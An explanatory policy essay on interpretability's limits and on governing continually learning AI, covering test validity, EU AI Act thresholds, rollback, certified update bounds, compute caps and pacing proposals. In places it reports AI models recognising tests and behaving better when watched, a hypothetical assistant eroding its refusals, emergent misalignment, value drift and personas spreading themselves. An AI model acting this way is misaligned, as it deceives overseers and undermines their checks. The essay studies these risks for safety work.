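The two best-known company teams have since moved away from the most ambitious version of this work. Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a goal it still considered far out of reach. Autoencoders left persistent errors, and networks compensated when researchers disabled a part, which made it hard to tell what that part had done. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, tries the simplest method first and measures whether it works. It wants results within about ten years, and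 especially values work that would be useful if AGI arrived in two to five years.

Anthropic's team made a similar move. Lindsey writes that the team's main goal used to be a full understanding of how models work, and that it now favours research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the company needs to explain incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. The change suggests that Anthropic no longer expects full understanding to arrive soon enough to rely on. Amodei's goal could still be met, because detecting most problems may not require full understanding.

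### Has interpretability made models safer?

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that anything someone wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better another way. It predicts that if a company discovered its model was deceptive, the discovery would most likely have come from asking the model questions.

Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, rejects most such criticism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), he argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. On safety, however, he conceded in August 2025 that "I still don't have a success story to point to here". When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training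 and instructions, apparently without looking inside the network. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

A good candidate for the missing success came soon afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become good at noticing tests. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations as it worked, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Ordinary testing had failed in the way Potts expected, and examining the model's activations partly fixed the problem.

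The method that worked needed only one pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda draws a broader lesson from this result and his DeepMind team's year of research on autoencoders. Autoencoders are good at finding unexpected concepts, but simple probes and subtractions work better when researchers already know which concept they want. This helps if models change often, since the simple tools also take the least work to rebuild.

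Potts's comparison with living things gets weaker as models start to learn from their users. A model that takes in new material every day is no longer a closed system, and its developer might need to keep a record of everything it learned from to explain how it came to behave as it does.

### Will new architectures make the work obsolete?

One objection to interpretability research is that researchers may spend years studying transformers and then find that the important AI systems use a different architecture. This objection is strongest against findings about a single model, which even the next update may invalidate.

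Methods last longer, as the work on Mamba and diffusion models shows, but they can also fall out of use. DeepMind's team cut back its work on autoencoders because of disappointing results, even though the transformer was still dominant. Skills may last longest. The team investigated the shutdown script without interpretability tools, by forming rival explanations and designing an experiment to tell them apart. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that most safety-relevant research on today's models contributes by showing which methods work. By that standard, the experience researchers gain from studying an old model is worth more than their detailed findings about it.

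Findings about one architecture can also help people design another. Potts notes that the discovery of the transformer circuit for continuing repeated patterns led to better versions of the family of networks that includes Mamba. This is a fair answer to the charge that interpretability is useless, but it also raises a safety problem, because interpretability research can speed up the changes that researchers then have to catch up with.

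### Can AI do the work again each time?

AI that can design new models may also be able to interpret them. DeepMind's team reports that agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations. The best evidence from a neighbouring field is Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. For each, it found training methods that improved the benchmark scores without making the models less capable.

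Claude had a score to improve in each case. Repairing a probe is similar, because the stored examples show whether the repair worked. AI should therefore be able to handle most of the damage from further training. An explanation of a circuit is harder to check. An AI system could write thousands of plausible ones, and if it were misaligned, it might have reasons to get some of them wrong.

Automated interpretability research also has to advance faster than the research that produces new architectures. Suppose a new architecture stays in use for 20 months and researchers need five months to build reliable tools for it, so they lack those tools for a quarter of the time it is in use. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the architecture lasts two months and the tools take two weeks, which is still a quarter. But if one of the original five months consists of checks that only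 people can do, the tools take about six weeks, and researchers lack them for 70% of the time.

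## Tests and rules that assume a fixed model

Companies and regulators usually judge an AI model around the time of its release. For example, testers check whether a new model will help with a cyberattack, and some legal duties depend on how much computing power went into training it. If the weights keep changing while people use the model, judgements that were correct at release can go out of date.

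### How a test result goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before its release, testers ask CodeBot to write malware, and it refuses. It gives limited help with known software vulnerabilities and includes suitable warnings. It also writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes the tests and goes into use.

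Unlike today's assistants, CodeBot updates its weights whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, the test report could be wrong in three ways:

1. New abilities. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
2. Weaker refusals. Programmers complain when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason for asking. CodeBot learns that giving in makes people happier.
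3. Better behaviour during tests. CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and is more careful when it gets them.

The second change can happen without an attack. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal are honest and five are criminals. If CodeBot can't tell them apart and learns only from how satisfied they are, it will do best by giving in to all 100.

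Test recognition is already a problem in models with fixed weights, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to notice Anthropic's tests before its release. Continual learning would make the problem worse. The other two changes can also happen when a developer trains an ordinary new version, but the developer can test that version before anyone uses it.

The Initiative compares a test result to something with a half-life, but has no data on how long that half-life would be. It probably depends heavily on what people teach the model. A year of sorting bills may teach an accounting assistant almost nothing about biological weapons, while a year in a university laboratory could teach another model a lot. A single expiry date for all tests would therefore be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

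Other safety documents would go out of date too. Developers publish descriptions of what each model can do, and investigators rely on version names to identify a model. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both caused it.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers do most of their safety training late, after a model has learned nearly everything else. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. Safety training can correct what the model picked up earlier, and no later training undoes the correction. If the model keeps learning from its users, that learning comes after the safety training and could undo it.

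Developers can also leave dangerous material, such as instructions for making a virus more lethal, out of the pre-training data. A model with fixed weights may still encounter it during a conversation but can work with only a limited amount at a time, whereas a model that keeps learning could absorb all of it over several months. Filtering what the model learns would help, but a malicious user could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. That would be harder to spot than an attempt to fine-tune a model through a developer's service today, because the user has to submit the whole dataset at once.

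Models with long memories are also harder to test. Automated tools can put a new model through thousands of simulated situations before release. But after months of work, an accounting assistant might remember a promise from March that explains an odd invoice in June. Although testers can invent a memory of the same size, making months of events fit together like this is much harder.

The essay describes three ways in which a model's values could change during use.

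One problem is uncontrolled generalisation. A developer can remove training examples that teach bad habits, but a model that keeps learning while it works can pick up any habit the work rewards. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. An accounting assistant might learn that clients like generous deductions, then become careless with the truth in other work as well. Researchers have seen models misbehave in unrelated situations after narrow training on bad behaviour. They call this emergent misalignment, and many of its triggers have surprised them.

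A model might also change its values by reflecting on them. For example, if being helpful to a client conflicts with being honest to the tax office, the model might conclude that one of the two always comes first. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for a broader version of this, in which an agent comes to see its old values as examples of a simpler and more general one. His main human example is people who start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mostly about maximising welfare. Such reasoning can lead to greater concern for animals, but also to conclusions that almost everyone would find appalling. A model without lasting memory loses its conclusions when the conversation ends, whereas a continual learner may keep them.

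The essay acknowledges that several researchers doubt reflection would change a model's deeper goals. But developers may encourage reflection themselves. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

Finally, values could spread between copies that share a memory or weight updates. In a weaker form of this, chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post prompts that recreated the same personas elsewhere. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because a copy with such values has a reason to pass them on. Even if only one copy in a million tries to shape later copies, it may face no competition from the rest.

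These arguments are about systems that don't yet exist, so we can't use them to estimate how often values would change. The essay expresses cautious optimism that training in good character will get harder to override. It also suggests that, as a precaution, a developer could give a model a small amount of character training every day before putting it back into use, so that safety training again comes last. The developer would have to do this for every separate set of weights, and it might not correct a bad habit that nobody had noticed.

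### Thresholds based on training computation

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties that apply to a model depend partly on how many operations were used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

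The Commission uses computation because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and because it combines a model's size with the amount of training data. For many large transformers,

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.

The threshold was already a poor fit for fixed models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Continual learning also makes it unclear how to count training that never ends.

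#### Updates by another company

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's legal duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. The duties then cover only the modification, but if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

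Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A company updates the model every day, using 10²² operations each time, a thousandth of the threshold. If regulators count each update separately, the company never reaches the threshold, but if they add the updates together, it does so after 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

The Commission does not specify which method to use. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, advises companies to keep a running total because other parts of the rules refer to cumulative computation and to a model's whole life.

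Adding the updates together would close an obvious loophole, but it wouldn't help much with small customers. If the model has 100 billion weights, 10²² operations a day are enough to train it on about 17 billion tokens. An accounting firm whose assistant learned from 10 million tokens a day would need more than 4,500 years to reach the threshold.

The assistant could become unsafe long before then. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning quickly weakened a model's safeguards, even when the people doing it meant no harm. The amount of computation is a reasonable guide to how much a model could learn from a large new dataset, but it poorly predicts the damage a few bad examples could do.

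#### Updates by the original developer

The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pre-training run, and counts any later work by the developer, before or after release, as work on the same model. A developer could therefore update a model every night for ten years without it counting as a new model.

Even so, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk has to keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life. Developers must also keep track of the computation. A model that started at 8 × 10²⁴ operations and received the same daily updates would reach the systemic-risk threshold after 200 days. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, or less if it could foresee reaching the threshold. A developer might dispute this count, because a passage in the Act describes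 the total as computation used "prior to deployment".

| Who makes the daily updates of 10²² operations | Original training | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Another company, with updates counted separately | 3 × 10²⁵ | It never crosses the one-third line |
| Another company, with updates added together | 3 × 10²⁵ | It reaches the line after 1,000 days |
| Original developer | 3 × 10²⁵ | It remains the same model, with continuing duties |
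| Original developer | 8 × 10²⁴ | It reaches the systemic-risk threshold after 200 days |

The Oxford Initiative lists the AI Act among the frameworks that assume a clear line between developing a model and using it. For the largest developers, the Act is more adaptable than this suggests, since their duties continue after release. But in its guidelines, the Commission asks for a mixture of ongoing measures and more thorough checks "at regular intervals", without specifying the intervals. A developer could run the thorough checks every three months while the model's weights changed every night. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

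#### Who is responsible for a small change

It may be unclear who is modifying the model. If a customer's corrections change weights that stay on the developer's computers, either of them could be the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

When another company's changes stay below the one-third threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for them. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible, unless the other company sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the other company to tell the developer what it has changed. Orrick therefore recommends contracts that require the other company to report its changes and let the developer audit them.

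Wilf-Townsend (2025) gives an example in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race, and a software company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent caused the change but may be the least able of the three to notice it.

AI companies now know the most about their models and have the most control over them. Continual learning would give some of that control to people who know much less. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might respond by setting rules for how developers allow their models to change. This seems the most practical approach while the weights stay on the developer's computers, because the developer can then limit, record or switch off the learning. It would do little about models that people download and retrain themselves.

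### Improvements that need no training

A system can also become much more capable while its weights stay fixed, and then a count of training operations misses the improvement entirely. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, divide such improvements into three main kinds:

1. More computation during use. A model with about 4 billion weights matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini on some tests by making many attempts and repeatedly combining them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
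2. Better tools and software. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
3. Restricted assets. A government might combine a model with classified information about weapons or software flaws, which the developer's testers have never seen.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got much better at coding by rewriting the software around a fixed model. Under the one-third test, those changes don't count as modifying the model.

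These improvements also spread easily. Pre-training a leading model is very expensive, but once someone has worked out how to build a good set of tools around it, others can copy the method. Developers give their own testers tools to try to anticipate this, but they can't test every combination that someone might think of later. Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as another problem of this kind, partly because malicious users could teach a model bad behaviour.

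The main objection is that the underlying model still sets most of a system's limits. Goemans and colleagues accept that tests of models remain useful and want other rules to supplement them. This is reasonable, since even the Darwin Gödel Machine could not get past the limits of its language model. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved from developers to others, but their examples don't depend on that interest.

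Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what a particular kind of user could get a model to do with a given amount of money and time, rather than what is the most it could ever do. For example, a test might cover a criminal group with $100,000 and six months. This makes the task manageable, but the answer would need updating whenever tools improved or computing got cheaper. They also propose rules for AI companies and cloud providers. These rules don't depend on the capabilities of one model.

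### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators already have a way to let software change after approval. In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for "predetermined change control plans". As Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the FDA's approach, manufacturers may make planned updates if they show beforehand that the updates will be safe. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews this plan together with the device. Changes that follow the plan then don't need separate approval.

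Suppose a program looks for tumours in chest X-rays. Its plan might work like this:

1. Every three months, the manufacturer retrains the program on X-rays from additional hospitals.
2. It tests the new version on a fixed set of X-rays containing 200 tumours, which it keeps out of training.
3. It releases the version only if it finds at least 190 of them, or 95%.
4. If the version fails, hospitals keep the old one.

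Teaching the program to look for broken ribs would fall outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the regulator.

Such a plan takes a lot of work before the first sale, because the manufacturer has to predict which changes it will want and collect reliable test cases. It can also let a bad version through by luck. A version that finds 94% of tumours overall has about a one-in-three chance of finding at least 190 of these 200. A larger test set would reduce this risk, but no fixed set would reveal a problem with patients unlike those in it.

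The AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes a system makes by learning don't count as substantial if its provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

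It is unclear how precise the description has to be. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool declares that the tool will adjust how it weighs qualifications and experience as an employer accepts or rejects candidates. After a year, the tool has learned that this employer rarely hires people with career breaks, and it ranks many mothers lower as a result. The provider predicted the kind of change but not its effect. If broad descriptions are enough, a system could learn almost anything without a new assessment, but if descriptions have to be very precise, it could learn very little without one.

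CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which gives the office some time. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to safety components in products from 2 August 2028. Systems in service by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. The provider of an older hiring tool might argue that the tool's design had stayed the same even though it had learned to rank people differently.

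Approval in advance suits systems with one job and a clear measure of success, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list everything that millions of people might teach it.

### Repeated tests, records and separate parts

A developer could also keep testing the model after release. The Oxford Initiative suggests limits on how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, with automatic retests when it exceeds those limits. Choosing what to measure is difficult because some harmless training moves a model's activations a long way, as earlier experiments found, and a small change can weaken a refusal.

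A large company might be able to afford to retest one shared model every week, at least with automated tests. If a million customers each had their own weights, the developer would have to test a sample. If one version in 1,000 had become dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, which could be enough to alert the developer. But the sample would include only about three of the 1,000 dangerous versions, and the rest would stay in use until someone found them. If only one version in the million were dangerous, the sample would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

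The Initiative also warns that a model could learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. A developer that controls the weights can avoid most of this by testing a saved copy and then deleting it. But the model could still adapt indirectly if the developer tries several updates and keeps the one with the best test results, because this tends to favour updates that happen to suit the test.

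Records of what a model has learned would help investigators trace a bad habit to its source. For an accounting assistant, they would include clients' financial details, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual users could raise serious privacy concerns. The records are also mainly useful once someone suspects a problem.

Another suggestion is to divide the model into a stable part that handles safety and a part that learns. This would protect the safety part from being overwritten, but the inputs it receives from the learning part could still change. If the learning part began to represent a dangerous request as routine maintenance, the safety part might no longer refuse it.

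### Undoing updates

When a test finds a problem, the simplest fix is to go back to an earlier version of the model. If the weights have changed, the developer can do this only if it has saved old versions or kept every update in a removable form.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the second option. The paper argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is losing its certification, because test reports and approvals refer to one exact file. The method uses the rounding in compressed models, which store each weight as one of a small number of values. If those values include 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, anything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so training may move a weight stored as 0.3 to 0.33, but not outside that range. The method saves the changes in a separate file, and the operator can restore the original model exactly by removing that file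 or rounding the weights again.

Liu and colleagues taught a published model with 8 billion weights six sets of facts in a row. After each set, all 6.9 billion weights that the method covered still rounded to their stored values. But the room for new learning shrank. In one run, recall of newly taught facts fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last, even though the researchers made more room after every second set by storing a new version of the model. Each new version would need its own tests.

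Liu and colleagues point out that the original test results do not apply to the updated model, which behaves differently. The operator can always restore the version that passed, but someone has to notice that this is necessary.

Restoring an earlier version also has drawbacks. If an accounting assistant picked up a bad habit in March and the firm noticed in June, restoring the February version would also remove three months of useful corrections. It wouldn't recover money the assistant had already sent to the wrong account, or change any copies that other people had made.

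### Mathematical limits on updates

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to prevent bad updates in advance. Their method finds a region around the current weights in which every possible setting meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task. Any update that stays in the region is then safe in that respect, whatever data produced it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the requirement and collect examples to measure it.
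2. Draw a box around the current weights by giving each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value.
3. Calculate the worst result that any weights in the box could produce, and make the box as large as possible while that result stays acceptable.
4. Let the model learn, and if an update takes a weight outside the box, move it back to the nearest edge.

The two-weight network that illustrated catastrophic forgetting shows both the benefit and the drawback. Both weights start at 1, and the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Suppose this answer must stay between 1.5 and 2.5. A box that keeps each weight between 0.75 and 1.25 guarantees this, because the weights then sum to between 1.5 and 2.5.

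Suppose the network must now also learn that the inputs (1, 0) give 3. Ordinary training raises the first weight to 3, and the method then moves it back to 1.25. This keeps the old answer acceptable, at 2.25, but it undoes almost all of the new learning, so the new answer is 1.25 instead of 3.

Weights of 3 and −1 would produce both correct answers, but no box that meets the requirement can include them. A box that contains both (1, 1) and (3, −1) must also contain (3, 1), which gives 4 for the old inputs. Slanted regions could include both solutions, and the method allows them, but they are more complicated to work with.

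The requirement also needs a safety margin, because the examples are only a sample. For an error rate, the measured worst case must stay below

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where δ is the highest acceptable error rate, β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong, and N is the number of examples. Suppose an accounting firm will accept payroll errors in 10% of cases and wants 99% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the worst measured error rate in the box must be no more than 5.2%. With 10,000 examples, it can be 8.5%.

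Checking the box on one example takes little computation, at most about four times as much as running the model on it. The main drawback is that the model learns new tasks less well. In one difficult test on handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% with the basic method. It rose to about 39% when the researchers protected the weights that mattered most to the first task, and to 73% when they also had a sample of the second task's data in advance. A company that knows what its model will need to learn next can therefore leave much more room for that learning, but an assistant that learns from the public will often face tasks nobody expected.

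The guarantees also get weaker in larger networks. The worst-case estimate becomes more pessimistic with every layer, so the method may have to keep the early layers almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image networks, on the last layer of a larger one, and on a single layer added to fixed commercial language models. This is far from testing a leading model that updates all its weights.

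Even a perfect calculation would guarantee only the behavior that the examples measure. A firm could prove that its assistant still handles payroll well even though the assistant has become more willing to help with fraud. The firm could add examples of fraud, but the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the examples, and criminals will look for requests unlike the examples.

The method is also of little use when AI designs a successor from scratch. A network with a different architecture has a different set of weights, so the box drawn around the old weights doesn't apply to it.

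## Rules on developers, computing power and pace

Tests, certificates and limits on weights apply to a particular model, so they don't cover a different one that AI designs later. Lawmakers can instead regulate something that changes more slowly: the company, its safety commitments, its chips, or how soon it uses a new model to build the next. These rules can still apply after the architecture changes, but each has a weakness.

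| Kind of rule | Who has to comply | Trigger | Who checks | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companies | Large developers | Research spending or revenue | Regulators, auditors, whistleblowers | Training so cheap that small companies can build powerful AI |
| Company safety frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | AI automating research, or speeding it up by a set amount | Mostly the company | Progress too fast to measure in time |
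| Limits on computing power | Chip sellers, cloud providers, developers | Sale or use of chips | Export officials, auditors | More efficient algorithms |
| Rules on pace | Leading developers | A new, stronger model | Auditors inside the company | Models that improve in many small steps |

### Duties on companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest case for regulating companies rather than individual products. US law regulates banks this way because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates drugs individually because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it is made. An AI assistant that learns from its users is more like the bank's product because it too can become riskier after release.

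Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because the law applies to developers, its duties could address dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a company might have a very capable agent that lacks information about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own tests even though the two together were dangerous.

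A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about training computation. One is how to count training that never ends. Another is whether the law applies to a new model that a company trains below the limit, using a better architecture discovered by a regulated model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that lawmakers could answer such questions, but in many different ways, and that companies might design their models to stay just under the limit. They also advise against using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

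The test would weaken if powerful AI became cheap to build. METR's simpler forecasting model assumes that software efficiency improves fivefold a year. If costs fell that fast, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $40 million in two years. The law would probably still cover the leading companies, because they could spend their savings on stronger models. But it would miss a growing number of smaller companies able to build what only the leaders can build now.

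California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

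SB 53 also covers models that a company never releases. The company's framework must address the risk that such a model evades oversight, and the company must send the state summaries of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have had to send California these summaries while it used Agent-4. But Agent-4 made a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so about 13 years' worth could have occurred between summaries.

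The revenue condition exempts a company that builds powerful AI but sells nothing. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would end this exemption. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A more serious weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. SB 53 can punish a company for breaking its commitments, but it does little if those commitments are too weak.

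### Company thresholds for automated AI research

Most frameworks set thresholds for AI that does AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has one for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its highest threshold at either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused.

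These thresholds describe results, so they would apply to a transformer, a network that rewrites its own weights, or an agent that edits its own software. But they are hard to measure. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only guess how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. Field argues that, in general, a more precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits a poorly understood risk less well.

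The timing of checks is also a problem. If a company progressed at five times the 2024 pace and checked its models every six months, it would make two and a half years' worth of 2024-pace progress between checks.

Passing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop anything either. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It has since delayed the pre-training of its next models by at least six weeks and moved staff to safety work, but its research continues.

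According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has a reason to stress such failures. But the developers' safety frameworks do permit such weakening. OpenAI's, for example, allows the company to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

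### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's promises are more credible if outsiders can check them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief executive and published in September, argues that companies should slow down and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

*An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's own arrangement, in which six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic compares this to the access of examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

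In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

When METR studied Anthropic's pace of progress, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about AI's role. Evaluators such as METR depend on agreements with the companies they examine and lack the legal powers that bank examiners have.

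Even so, embedded evaluators suit changing models better than tests fixed in advance. If a company starts updating a model's weights every night, the evaluators working there can find out and ask different questions. They would struggle more with the volume of work, since six people can't read everything that thousands of AI agents produce.

### Limits on computing power

Governments can limit computing power when companies buy chips, rent them, or use them. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Cloud providers, which rent out chips, could check who their customers are and look for unusual patterns of use. Goemans and colleagues see major legal and privacy obstacles to this, and doubt that a dangerous project would always use enough computing power to stand out.

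The newest proposals would limit how a developer divides its own chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a 15% cap on the share used to make AI more capable. In their example of a company without a cap, that share is 64%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company's total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as METR's simpler model assumes, its research gets back to today's amount after *t* years, where

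0.15 × 2.6^t = 0.64.

The cap would cause a delay of about one and a half years. More efficient algorithms would shorten the delay, because each chip would support more research. The cap would have to get tighter over time to keep its effect.

Checking a cap takes a lot of record-keeping. A companion website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), proposes these steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and which model and data it used.
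2. AI and human reviewers decide whether each job makes AI more capable.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Suppose a company disguises some of its capabilities research as safety work, and this makes up 5% of the computing power it reports as going to other projects. If the choice of projects is proportional to the computing power they use, the chance that at least one of the 30 is a disguised one is

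1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The auditor would still have to recognise it. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a real slowdown, partly because a company could also use chips elsewhere. They argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

Continual learning would also cause problems for the cap. The proposal counts the computing power used for conversations with customers if the company later trains on them. In its example, those conversations account for only 2% of all computing power. If a model learned from every conversation, all the computing power used to serve customers would count. Regulators would have to ban such a product, raise the cap or create an exemption that companies could then use to improve their models.

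### Waiting periods and other rules on pace

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". As Field recounts, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. But as late as November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" meant in practice.

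Some proposals had already put numbers on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out the AI Futures Project's four options in August:

1. A temporary pause on making leading models more capable.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
3. A wait of perhaps nine months before a company may use a new model for AI research.
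4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

They prefer the fourth in principle but think it would take the most preparation. Their example limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that used the full 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, so the limit would have to be much lower or last only briefly.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law that includes a shorter wait. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that a government agency could extend. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause.

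Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competition and investors.

A waiting period slows development proportionally more when AI is improving faster. Suppose each model takes three months to build the next. If research stopped during a 90-day wait, each round would take twice as long. If AI had cut the round to two weeks, the same wait would make it more than seven times as long. The real delay would be smaller, because the company could continue its research with older models.

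Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same method, Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. All these figures are medians of wide ranges, from a model whose predicted dates have changed a lot within a year. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting the effect of any one of them.

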